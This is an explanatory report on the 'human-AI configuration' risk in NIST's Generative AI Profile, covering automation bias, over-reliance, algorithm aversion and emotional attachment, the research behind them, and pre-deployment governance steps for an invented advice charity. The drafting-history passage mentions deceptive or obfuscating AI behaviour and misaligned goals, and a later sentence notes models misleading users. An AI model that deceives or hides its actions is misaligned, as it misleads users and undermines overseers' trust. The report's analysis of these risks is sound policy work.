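# Human-AI Configuration as a Risk in NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

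## What NIST means by human-AI configuration

Human-AI configuration is one of twelve risks of generative AI that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described in a voluntary guide in July 2024. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce new text, images or sound. The risk mostly concerns the people who use such a system. They may treat it as human, avoid it without good reason, defer to it too much, or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. It writes standards and guidance and does not regulate companies.

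The guide builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is meant for organisations of any size that design, deploy or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation. Map establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks found in mapping, and Manage covers what the organisation does about them, including monitoring, incident response and switching a system off. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map, and repeat the cycle as things change. It does not intend the functions as a checklist, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

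A NIST "profile" applies the AI RMF to one setting or technology. The profile for generative AI is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1 and usually called "the Profile". It pairs the twelve risks with just over 200 suggested actions, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024). The other risks range from help with building chemical weapons to the environmental cost of training models. NIST included only risks with a body of evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems.

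### The five failures

NIST defines the risk as "Arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can affect the human in any of five ways. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented nonprofit, Millbrook Advice, whose forty caseworkers help people with rent arrears and benefit claims. Millbrook uses a language model in an assistant that drafts letters and answers for the caseworkers, and in a chat service named Millie that answers clients directly when the office is closed.

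Anthropomorphization means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to an AI system. For example, a client might ask Millie to talk to the landlord, mistake a friendly reply for a promise, and so never call a caseworker. NIST's wording covers only people who do this "inappropriately", which seems right, since a caseworker who complains that Millie is in a bad mood does no harm.

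Algorithmic aversion (psychologists usually say "algorithm aversion") means avoiding an automated system even when using it would give better results. Millbrook's most experienced caseworker has written every letter by hand since she saw the assistant get a rule wrong in its first week. Her clients wait two days longer than anyone else's for letters that are no better. If the assistant's drafts were worse than her own, refusing to use them would be good judgment rather than aversion.

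Automation bias is excessive deference to an automated system's output. For example, a caseworker correctly calculates a client's entitlement, notices a different figure in the system's draft, and changes hers to match.

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its performance warrants. The assistant explains eligibility rules well but is unreliable on appeal deadlines. After some months of decent drafts, though, nobody at Millbrook looks up the deadlines any more.

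Automation bias and over-reliance are hard to separate. NIST describes over-reliance as an example of automation bias, although the definition lists them separately. Automation bias can be read as a tendency in a person's judgment, and over-reliance as the resulting pattern of use, which can also have other causes, such as a workload that leaves no time for checking. If an auditor cannot tell which term fits a case, that is probably because the terms overlap.

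"Emotional entanglement" is NIST's term, and NIST does not define it further. It most naturally means becoming emotionally involved with an AI system in a way that may harm the user. For example, a recently widowed client first wrote to Millie about his rent. He now writes for hours every night, has stopped seeing his friends, and is distraught when the service goes down for maintenance.

### What Section 2.7 adds

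The Profile explains each risk in a short section. Section 2.7, on human-AI configuration, has three brief paragraphs with links to a few studies.

NIST first describes avoidance. Experts in a field may not know much about how AI systems work, and so may be needlessly "averse" to them. The experts then miss out on the benefits, and so do others, such as the clients at Millbrook who wait for handwritten letters.

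The second paragraph is about deference. NIST suggests that because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable, people may over time come to rely on it too much, or may think its content is better than content from other sources when it is not. Users stay alert when a system gets every third answer wrong, but when it gets only every fiftieth wrong they have little reason to keep checking, and so they miss the remaining errors. An organisation therefore can't assume that a better model will reduce this problem.

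NIST adds that automation bias can make other risks worse, including confabulation (false content that a model presents with confidence) and bias in the model's output. For example, if the assistant invents an appeal deadline, the harm to the client comes when a caseworker believes the date and sends the letter. Human review is often the last control between a bad output and its consequences, and it stops working when reviewers defer to the model, even if the procedure still requires it. In Section 2.2 of the Profile, NIST gives a similar example of doctors who make a wrong diagnosis because they trusted a confabulated summary of a patient's records.

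NIST gives emotional entanglement one sentence, writing that there "may also be concerns" about it and that it could lead to negative psychological impacts. This is tentative for a document that NIST limited to risks supported by evidence. NIST does not mention who is vulnerable, what the impacts are, or how to recognise entanglement in a user.

Anthropomorphization gets nothing at all in Section 2.7, though it stands first in the definition. What NIST has to offer on it is elsewhere. In Section 2.2 it warns that a language model could falsely assert that it is human or has human traits. A footnote to the list of risks reports the view of some commenters that "hallucination", the popular word for confabulation, itself attributes human characteristics to software. ("Confabulation" is hardly innocent here, since neurologists use it for a symptom in human patients.)

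Reducing deference to AI can increase aversion to it. Suppose Millbrook's caseworkers receive 200 drafts in a month, 180 correct and 20 wrong. They accept 12 of the wrong drafts and reject 18 of the correct ones. If we measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct outputs that they reject, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is 10%. The director then sends round a stern warning about AI errors. Next month the mix of drafts is the same, but the caseworkers accept only 4 wrong drafts and reject 72 correct ones. Over-reliance has fallen to 20%, but under-reliance has risen to 40%, and the number of drafts they misjudged has risen from 30 to 76.

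That may still be worthwhile, because a missed deadline can lose a client her home, while a needless rewrite takes twenty minutes. But nobody could tell from the first figure alone. The sensible aim is to rely on the system for each task as much as its performance on that task warrants, for example by using the assistant heavily for eligibility rules and not at all for deadlines. NIST implies this aim through the qualifiers "unnecessarily", "unjustifiably" and "excessive", which only make sense if there is a right amount of reliance. It leaves the organisation to work out what that amount is.

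### How a neutral term became a risk

The AI RMF of 2023 uses "human-AI configuration" as a neutral term. GOVERN 3.2, an outcome under the Govern function, calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" and for oversight of AI systems. In Appendix C, NIST says these configurations range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may make a decision itself, defer to a human expert, or give an additional opinion to a person who decides. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may not need oversight. In this sense Millbrook has two configurations, one in which a caseworker reviews every draft and one in which Millie answers clients directly.

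In the AI RMF, NIST warned that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and that in some perceptual judgment tasks, a human and an AI together can make more biased decisions than either alone. But it also noted that a well-organised combination can improve overall performance. It called for more study of how far people feel able to challenge AI output, and suggested collecting data on how often and why they overrule it.

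The term changed meaning on April 29, 2024, when NIST released a draft of the Profile that listed human-AI configuration as a risk. *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, reprints the draft's definitions. The draft defined the risk much more broadly than the final text does. Besides aversion, automation bias "or over-reliance" (a single item at that stage), anthropomorphization and emotional entanglement, it included misaligned or wrongly specified goals, deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems, and abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by humans. A chatbot that flatters its user, a model that hides what it is doing and a fraudster who writes phishing emails would all have counted as the same risk.

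NIST apparently thought the subject was not yet ready for standards. JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon* (2024) reports that another draft NIST released that day, a plan for international AI standards, listed human-AI configuration among the topics where standards are needed but require "significant foundational work" first.

In the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, NIST (2024) asked for comments on the drafts by June 2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of very capable AI, asked NIST to move misalignment out of human-AI configuration and into its own category. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and that it can arise without any human interacting with the system. The institute proposed that human-AI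 configuration then cover aversion, automation bias or over-reliance, "inappropriate anthropomorphism" and emotional entanglement.

The final text, which NIST released on July 26, 2024, follows that half of the proposal almost item for item, including the qualifier on anthropomorphism. NIST did not adopt the other half. It removed mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI from this category but did not place them in another, and none of the Profile's twelve risks is misalignment. The letter did not necessarily decide the matter. NIST also received comments from others, including Amazon, the American Bankers Association and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and its own decision to exclude speculative risks may explain the cut equally well.

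Narrowing the category made it more coherent. It now covers only things that people do or undergo, all of which an organisation can look for by observing its users. But a team working only from this heading will not think to check whether the model itself misleads people, which sometimes causes them to over-rely on it.

NIST also removed human misuse, but not completely. The draft's phrase about abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing appears in the final Profile, in a general passage on the sources of risk. In footnote 5, NIST suggests one possible grouping of the twelve risks, partly derived from a UK-commissioned scientific report on AI safety: technical risks, "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)", and risks to society at large. Human-AI configuration is listed under misuse, along with weapons information and cyberattacks.

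That placement makes little sense under the final definition, because the caseworker who trusts a wrong deadline is not misusing anything and the widower who writes to Millie every night is not malicious. It does make sense under the draft's definition, which included misuse. The footnote is most likely left over from the draft, though this is an inference and NIST may have meant "misuse" loosely. NIST's passage on where risks come from supports the inference, because it treats human misuse and interactions between a human and an AI system as separate sources. It is safer to ignore the footnote when assigning responsibility. Following it at Millbrook would assign this risk to whoever blocks abusive accounts, but the people who can address it are those who train caseworkers and design Millie.

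### Where the Profile stands in late 2026

The Profile is not legally binding, but it can still matter in law. Sheppard Mullin pointed out when the draft appeared that state legislators had begun to propose AI bills with a defence for companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. The details of any such defence depend on the statute, so a company that operates in Texas, for instance, should check the conditions in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) before relying on the Profile for protection there.

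Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed NIST to write the Profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an AI action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation did not withdraw the Profile, and in mid-2026 NIST still presented it on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page as the framework's companion for generative AI.

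The same page carried the notice that NIST is revising the AI RMF. A note above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites as part of the background the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Human-AI configuration is not on that list, but GOVERN 3.2 could be affected because it sits under a heading about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could keep the sentence but move it, which would change its number. The Profile's suggested actions take their numbers from the AI RMF, so anyone who cites either document in a policy or an audit should record the version.

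Newer NIST publications also use a different name for the technology. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The order changes only the name. Its definition of SI, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order does not require agencies to alter earlier documents, and NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page applies that exception to NIST's completed work, so the 2023 AI RMF and the Profile keep their wording. New drafts use the new term. In November, NIST (2026) announced a report on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". The revised AI RMF will presumably use it too, so a search for NIST's later work on this risk should cover both names.

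## The research behind the definition and what later studies found

Section 2.7 of the Profile links to four works about people who abandon a forecasting model, readers who rate advertising copy, blame for AI failures, and the companion app Replika. Some do not support the sentences NIST attached them to, which matters to anyone citing the Profile as evidence that the failures it describes happen.

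### Aversion

NIST suggests that experts who do not know how AI systems work may avoid them needlessly. As evidence, it links to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. Participants forecast how well business students would do in their degree, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was, some saw how accurate a human was (usually themselves), some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their cash bonus.

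The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in all five experiments. Human forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model beat the human. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, these people were still clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results. Seeing a human's mistakes had no such effect. Because the researchers randomly assigned what each person saw, the experiments show that seeing an algorithm err makes people less likely to choose it.

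That supports half of NIST's sentence. People do avoid systems that would serve them better, but not out of ignorance. Participants who had never seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecasts. These participants were lab volunteers and online workers, not experts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which found that people with expertise in a subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and did worse. Millbrook's most experienced caseworker fits this research well. She gave up on the assistant after it got a rule wrong, and a lecture on how language models work would not address her reason for avoiding it.

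How far the finding applies to generative AI is less clear. Participants had to choose either the model or the human outright, whereas a caseworker can keep half a draft and rewrite the rest. A forecast is also a single number that anyone can later score, so it was easy to show that avoiding the statistical model was a mistake. With drafted letters, somebody first has to establish that the drafts are better. NIST's reference list includes a 2020 overview of algorithm aversion by Jussupow and colleagues, but Section 2.7 does not link to it, and the overview predates today's chatbots.

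More recent reviews suggest that aversion is real but small on average, and that it varies widely. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than one of the AI option about 56% of the time. They argue that the size of the effect depends heavily on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. According to the project's page, *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, the effect is smaller in more realistic studies.

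Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), tried to explain the unevenness. They found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, people tend to prefer humans. The review covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT's Sloan business school. Neither review shows that people were wrong to avoid AI.

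Medicine offers a clearer case of professionals not using good answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. So the physicians with access either discounted the model's answers or did not know how to get good ones from it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

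Later trials had better results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 did better than other physicians on patient-care tasks, though they took longer, and in a 2026 trial diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But adding a physician did not reliably improve on the AI alone in either trial.

Physicians often have a reason for their reluctance. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) traces much of it to models that give a conclusion without showing how they arrived at the evidence. It also mentions a model that suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which could be dangerous. A doctor who is wary after noticing such a suggestion does not seem "unnecessarily" averse.

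### Overrating AI content

NIST also writes that people may "unjustifiably perceive" AI content to be of higher quality than content from other sources, and links to *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), by Zhang and Gosline. They had ten professional writers at a large consulting firm, and GPT-4, write short advertisements for products such as an air fryer and short campaign messages on subjects such as recycling. Some texts came from a human alone, some came from GPT-4 alone, and for the rest, one wrote a draft and the other produced the final version. Then 1,203 people recruited online rated the texts. A third of them knew nothing about who wrote each text, a third knew only that humans and AI were both involved, and a third knew the source of each text.

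Raters who did not know that AI was involved preferred GPT-4's texts to the professionals', giving them 5.29 against 4.93 on a seven-point satisfaction scale. This preference was not unjustified, because the raters cannot have favoured the texts for being written by AI. When raters knew the source, their ratings of the human texts rose slightly and their ratings of the AI texts did not change significantly. The only bias Zhang and Gosline found was in favour of humans, as the paper's title indicates, and it is hard to see why NIST cited the paper for this sentence.

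*Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, found a bias in the same direction. Raters could not tell AI texts from human ones, but they favoured texts labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%.

NIST's claim could still be right if fluent writing makes a text seem more reliable than it is, even to readers who don't know where it came from. That would matter a great deal for Millbrook's letters, which have to be correct as well as pleasant to read. But Zhang and Gosline measured how much people liked advertisements, which are mostly meant to be liked, and did not test whether raters could spot mistakes.

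Their data fit NIST's sentence about experts better. When the professionals received GPT-4's draft and had the final say, their edits removed the draft's advantage: raters gave the result 4.95, about the same as the professionals' unaided work and well below GPT-4's score on its own. This is weak evidence because the study had only ten writers, but unlike *Algorithm Aversion*, it concerns experts and generative AI.

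### Deferring to wrong advice

For automation bias, NIST links to *How do people react to AI failure?* (2023), by Jones-Jang and Park. In their first experiment, 541 US adults read a short story in which a patient dies after brain surgery, or a jury rejects a claim against someone who stole the reader's life savings. The surgeon or jury was human in some versions and an AI in others. Readers rated the fairness of the outcome at 2.72 out of 5 when humans were responsible and 2.28 when an AI was.

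Nobody in these stories receives advice and decides whether to follow it, so the experiment could not have detected deference. Jones-Jang and Park use "automation bias" differently, to mean the expectation that a machine will perform consistently. They argue that people who expect this are more disappointed when the machine fails. They attribute 0.10 of the 0.44-point gap to that disappointment, and most of the gap remains unexplained. They also find a small effect in the opposite direction, because readers thought the AI had less control over the outcome and blamed it slightly less.

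A second experiment, with 599 people, compared stories with a 97% chance of success to stories with a 50% chance. Readers judged the AI more harshly than the human only in the 97% stories. But in the job-interview version, the 97% was the applicant's chance of getting the job, not the AI's accuracy, so it is doubtful that the experiment changed readers' trust in machines.

The paper's useful idea is that deference and aversion can follow one another. If Millbrook introduces its assistant as practically infallible, caseworkers may trust it until its first visible mistake and then avoid it. But the paper is a poor source to cite for a sentence about excessive deference, and better experiments exist.

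*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that actually came from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong more often than a decent product's would be, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

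That product did not generate text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a successor to the report NIST drew on in part for its grouping of risks, cites the mammography experiment on automation bias, along with a 2000 paper on accountability and a 2010 paper on complacency. Much of the research cited on this subject predates chatbots. According to the review, fluent, confident language plausibly makes deference worse, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

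Since then, researchers have studied deference to language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources. They judged whether those sources supported the model's answer and could change their own answers.

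The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the sources for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it.

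NIST warns in Section 2.2 that made-up citations may lead people to trust false output. The physicians' results suggest that real documents can do the same if a reader wrongly thinks they support that output. But the split is a correlation in a small number of cases. Nobody assigned the supportive sources at random, and a physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. The gain in accuracy also may not be due entirely to the model, since every physician answered alone first, and a second look at a question might help a little even without a model.

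Randomized studies also show harm from bad advice. *AI Consilium* reports that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a randomized simulation closer to generative AI, in which 20 trainee radiologists assessed written breast-imaging cases. Trainees with a higher level of training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though with so few participants the true figure could be quite different.

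Not every study finds deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers found no traces of the chatbot in those physicians' notes, and a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing them from the other physicians' notes. There was also no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it covers all the consultations together, so physicians could still have followed the chatbot in the few cases where it was badly wrong.

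These experiments do not test NIST's claim that over-reliance develops "over time". Most of them show what professionals do in a single session. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct AI readings were apparently enough to build considerable trust, which suggests that trust can form quickly. But nobody in that experiment had received decent drafts for months, as Millbrook's caseworkers have.

### Whether better models make deference safer

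Deferring to a system that is usually right is reasonable, and more so as the system improves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI model that is not a language model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of these, pathologists adopted its error in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm. Accuracy improved more often than it declined. In the 2024 trial with physicians, the average physician would also have scored higher by deferring more to the language model.

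The opposing worry is that people stop checking and miss the errors that remain. The dermatology study also gives this some support. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw at least one supporting source, the model's answer was right 92.9% of the time, against 65.8% when they saw none. Apparent support was therefore a good reason to trust the answer, but physicians also gave up a right answer for a wrong one most often when the sources seemed to support the model.

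Both views can be true because they concern different quantities. Suppose Millbrook replaces its assistant with a better one, which gets 4 drafts in 200 wrong instead of 20. The caseworkers used to accept 12 of the 20 wrong drafts, but now they have stopped checking and accept all 4. Over-reliance has risen from 60% to 100% of wrong drafts, while the number of wrong letters has fallen from 12 to 4. Most clients are better off. That would change if the four remaining errors were all missed appeal deadlines, or if Millbrook had dropped its other checks because of the new model's reputation.

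This research lacks an experiment that varies a model's accuracy and measures how many of its errors people catch. Each study here used a system with a roughly fixed error rate, and comparing pathologists with dermatologists can't replace an experiment that varies that rate.

### Human qualities and emotional attachment

Section 2.7 links to no study devoted to anthropomorphization. The closest linked work is by Jones-Jang and Park, who found that readers thought an AI surgeon or jury had less control over events than a human one. This is little evidence that people mistake AI for a person, although reading a one-paragraph story about a robot doctor is very different from talking with a chatbot for months.

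Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) came closer to such conversations in *Digital Companionship*. They surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, many of whom were drawn to the systems' humanlike qualities. An earlier version was titled *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025). Someone who says this knows the chatbot is not a person, and it isn't obvious that NIST's word "inappropriately" applies. Because the researchers chose heavy users, the study can't show how common such feelings are among ordinary users, and it was not designed to show what the feelings cause.

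On emotional entanglement, NIST links to *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024), in which Ciriello and colleagues examine Replika through what they call a dialectical inquiry, a method that works through the tensions within a subject. NIST words its sentence tentatively, which suits a method that does not measure how many users come to harm.

There is earlier and more direct evidence that some do. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. They found signs of harm from emotional dependence on the app, but also noted that using it appears to have benefits. People who post in such a forum are unlikely to be typical users, so the posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

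The posts also can't separate the app's effect from people's reasons for using it. The widower who writes to Millie every night was grieving before he started. He may have stopped seeing his friends because of Millie, or he may have turned to Millie because he could no longer face them. Millbrook should be concerned about him either way, but if grief is the cause, cutting off his access would take away some comfort and leave him just as alone.

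## Setting rules and roles before a system is deployed

The Profile lists its suggested actions in tables, and each action has a number and one or more risk tags. GV-3.2-003, for example, is the third action under GOVERN 3.2. Of the 212 actions, 58 have the human-AI configuration tag: 14 under Govern, 10 under Map, 23 under Measure and 11 under Manage. Seventeen of the 58 have no other tag.

The 58 actions tagged "Human-AI Configuration" in the profile's tables are a poor guide to the risk. Many concern incident response, vendor contracts or content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed). NIST wrote the actions mainly around the four subjects its public working group considered: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents. How people come to trust a system or grow attached to one was not a separate subject.

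The filter also misses relevant actions. GV-1.3-001 names three of the five failures but lacks the tag. The action on recording when staff override a system lacks it too. A text search for the tag can miss MS-2.2-002 because NIST left out the hyphen there. No action mentions automation bias or over-reliance on a system's output, and the term "over-reliance" appears only in connection with third-party data and quantitative metrics. An organisation that wants to control either failure has to add it to the actions itself.

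NIST also left some AI RMF outcomes out of the Profile, including GOVERN 2.2 on staff training and MAP 3.5 on human oversight. For these, it refers readers to the AI RMF and its Playbook, an online collection of suggestions for each outcome. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and plans to update it once the revised AI RMF is released.

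Seven Govern and Map actions matter most before launch. This section illustrates them using the months before Millbrook switched on its drafting assistant and Millie. Both run on the same language model, which Millbrook buys from a vendor.

### Risk tiers

In GV-1.3-001, NIST lists factors to consider when setting risk tiers, which are levels, such as low or high, that determine how much scrutiny a system gets. One factor is psychological impact, such as anthropomorphization, algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement.

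Millbrook first has to decide whether to assign a tier to the model as a whole or to each use of it. Assessing each use separately is worth the extra time because a caseworker will read every draft from the assistant before it goes out, while nobody will read Millie's answers before the client does. A single assessment would be quicker and would avoid two verdicts on the same software, but it couldn't describe both arrangements.

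If Millbrook considered only the harm a wrong answer could do, the assistant would rank above Millie, because a wrong deadline in a letter can cause a client to lose her home. Psychological effects raise Millie's rank, because its users will write alone, at night, and often when they are in trouble. Both systems probably belong in the top tier, and Millbrook should record the reason for each, since the two reasons require different controls.

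Experts have ranked this kind of risk differently depending on how they were asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. One of the survey's 24 risks, "overreliance & unsafe use", covers most of NIST's category, including emotional dependence but not algorithmic aversion. It ranked 20th by expected severity, but 8th when the experts each chose the three risks that concerned them most.

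Part of the gap may come from the method. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but chose their top concerns from the whole list. The severity scale also extended to catastrophes such as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that it may have missed some of what worried people. The experts still gave every risk, on average, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, assuming cost-effective precautions, though these figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies. A ranking based on catastrophic harm is of little use to Millbrook, whose worst realistic outcome is an eviction or a client in crisis. The experts' rating of health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance is probably a better guide for an advice service, where one bad answer can also seriously harm someone.

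This step has failed if the tier doesn't change how the organisation manages the system. In its Playbook, NIST suggests allocating oversight resources to each level and setting a maximum risk above which the organisation won't deploy a system. Putting Millie in the top tier doesn't reduce the risk if no one at Millbrook has extra time to read its conversations.

### Acceptable uses and refusals

In GV-3.2-003, NIST suggests defining acceptable uses for each human-AI configuration, with criteria for the queries a system should refuse.

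Millbrook should limit the assistant to tasks the model does well. Tests before launch show that it explains eligibility rules well but gets appeal deadlines wrong, so deadlines should be excluded. Allowing every task and telling caseworkers to be careful would be simpler and would let staff discover unplanned uses, but caseworkers wouldn't know from a general warning which sentence to distrust. Millbrook could exclude deadlines with a rule in the staff handbook, or by having the software leave the date blank until a caseworker enters it. The blank is better because it leaves no date for a caseworker to accept absent-mindedly. Staff may still get around it by asking another chatbot for the date. Signs of this would include dates that match no entry in the official calendar and complaints that the blank is a nuisance.

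Deciding how narrow to make Millie is harder. The *Map* page of NIST's Playbook contrasts open-ended chatbots, whose risks are hard to map, with a task-specific chatbot that gives templated answers along a fixed path. A narrow Millie could give opening hours, explain common forms and book appointments. It would be far less likely to give a made-up deadline, and few people would spend their evenings talking to it. But it couldn't help a client who writes at eleven at night about a bailiff's letter that fits none of the templates. She may then ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no information about Millbrook's rules.

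A reasonable compromise is to let Millie discuss housing and benefits freely but refuse to state deadlines, predict the outcome of a case or present itself as a friend. The policy should also cover what Millie does after refusing, which is just as important. The Profile notes that people disclose mental health problems to chatbots and, when in distress, react badly to unhelpful replies. "I can't help with that" is a poor answer to someone who has just described wanting to die. In such cases, the policy should require Millie to give a crisis number and should name the person Millie alerts.

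The same applies to ordinary mistakes. GV-3.2-004 covers user feedback, including thorough instructions and any means of recourse. At Millbrook, this means a client can ask a caseworker to check anything Millie wrote. If clients keep rewording a question after a refusal, either the limits are in the wrong place or Millie's replies don't explain them.

### Who oversees what

In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that each entry in an organisation's inventory of AI systems include human oversight roles, known issues and the version of the underlying model. In the Playbook's guidance on GOVERN 3.2, NIST advises organisations to distinguish people who oversee a system from people who use it.

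By that distinction, a caseworker who checks a draft is a user, even if the procedure calls her check "human oversight". She should keep checking, because she knows the client and can spot errors an outsider would miss, but she is also the person most exposed to automation bias. An overseer would review many drafts to see whether caseworkers still catch the mistakes. Millbrook could give that job to a senior caseworker, who knows the law but may be reluctant to criticise colleagues, or to someone from another charity, who would be more independent but slower. For Millie, the overseer would read a sample of the previous night's conversations, and Millbrook would have to tell clients about this.

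The European Union has gone further than NIST by putting automation bias into law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Article 26 requires deployers, who use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

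Laux and Ruschemeier object that a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider could read Article 14 as requiring only a warning in the manual, and the overseer could read that warning and still approve whatever the system produces. They argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, courts should interpret it as demanding measures that make the bias less likely.

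They also point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias, which include the interface and the instructions but also tiredness, workload, training, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Millbrook's vendor can change how a draft looks on the screen, but only Millbrook can decide that a caseworker handles 15 letters a day instead of 30.

The wording of Article 14 may reflect the lack of a proven remedy for automation bias that could be written into law. Laux and Ruschemeier mention measures that US reformers have suggested against racial and gender bias in courts, such as reminders built into the software, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of decisions. These may not carry over to automation bias, which psychologists mostly treat as a problem of attention. A provider worried about Article 14 also has a reason to overcorrect and make overseers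 distrust its system too much, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases it decides. The Millbrook director's stern warning about AI errors also led to too much distrust.

Whether or not the Act applies to it, Millbrook can use this argument to choose between a banner that says "AI can make mistakes" and a change in how people work. The banner is easy to add and may help new staff. Slowing the work down, or having caseworkers look up the deadline before they open the draft, adds minutes to every letter but does not depend on anyone remembering that they are biased. Millbrook should use the extra time on letters where an error would have serious consequences.

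Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because a person can make the same mistake without a machine. They add that experts may have to look for signs such as the times at which overseers approved decisions. If a caseworker approved 40 letters in 20 minutes, she averaged 30 seconds on each, and an auditor can conclude that she did not check the deadlines without knowing what she was thinking. But the auditor can only do this if Millbrook decided before launch to keep a record of approval times.

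### Writing down what should happen

In MP-1.1-003, NIST suggests that an organisation's plan for measuring risks include the human-AI configurations it expects, foreseeable misuse, past incidents, and the cognitive biases of people who design, introduce or use the system, such as confirmation bias, funding bias and groupthink. NIST's examples don't include automation bias, which Millbrook should add to its plan.

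NIST's examples are still useful because they concern the people who run the project. Suppose a donor paid for Millie on condition that it launched by spring. The director then has a reason to read mixed test results as good. Stating this in a document she will sign is awkward, but without it an outside reader could not know to discount her optimism.

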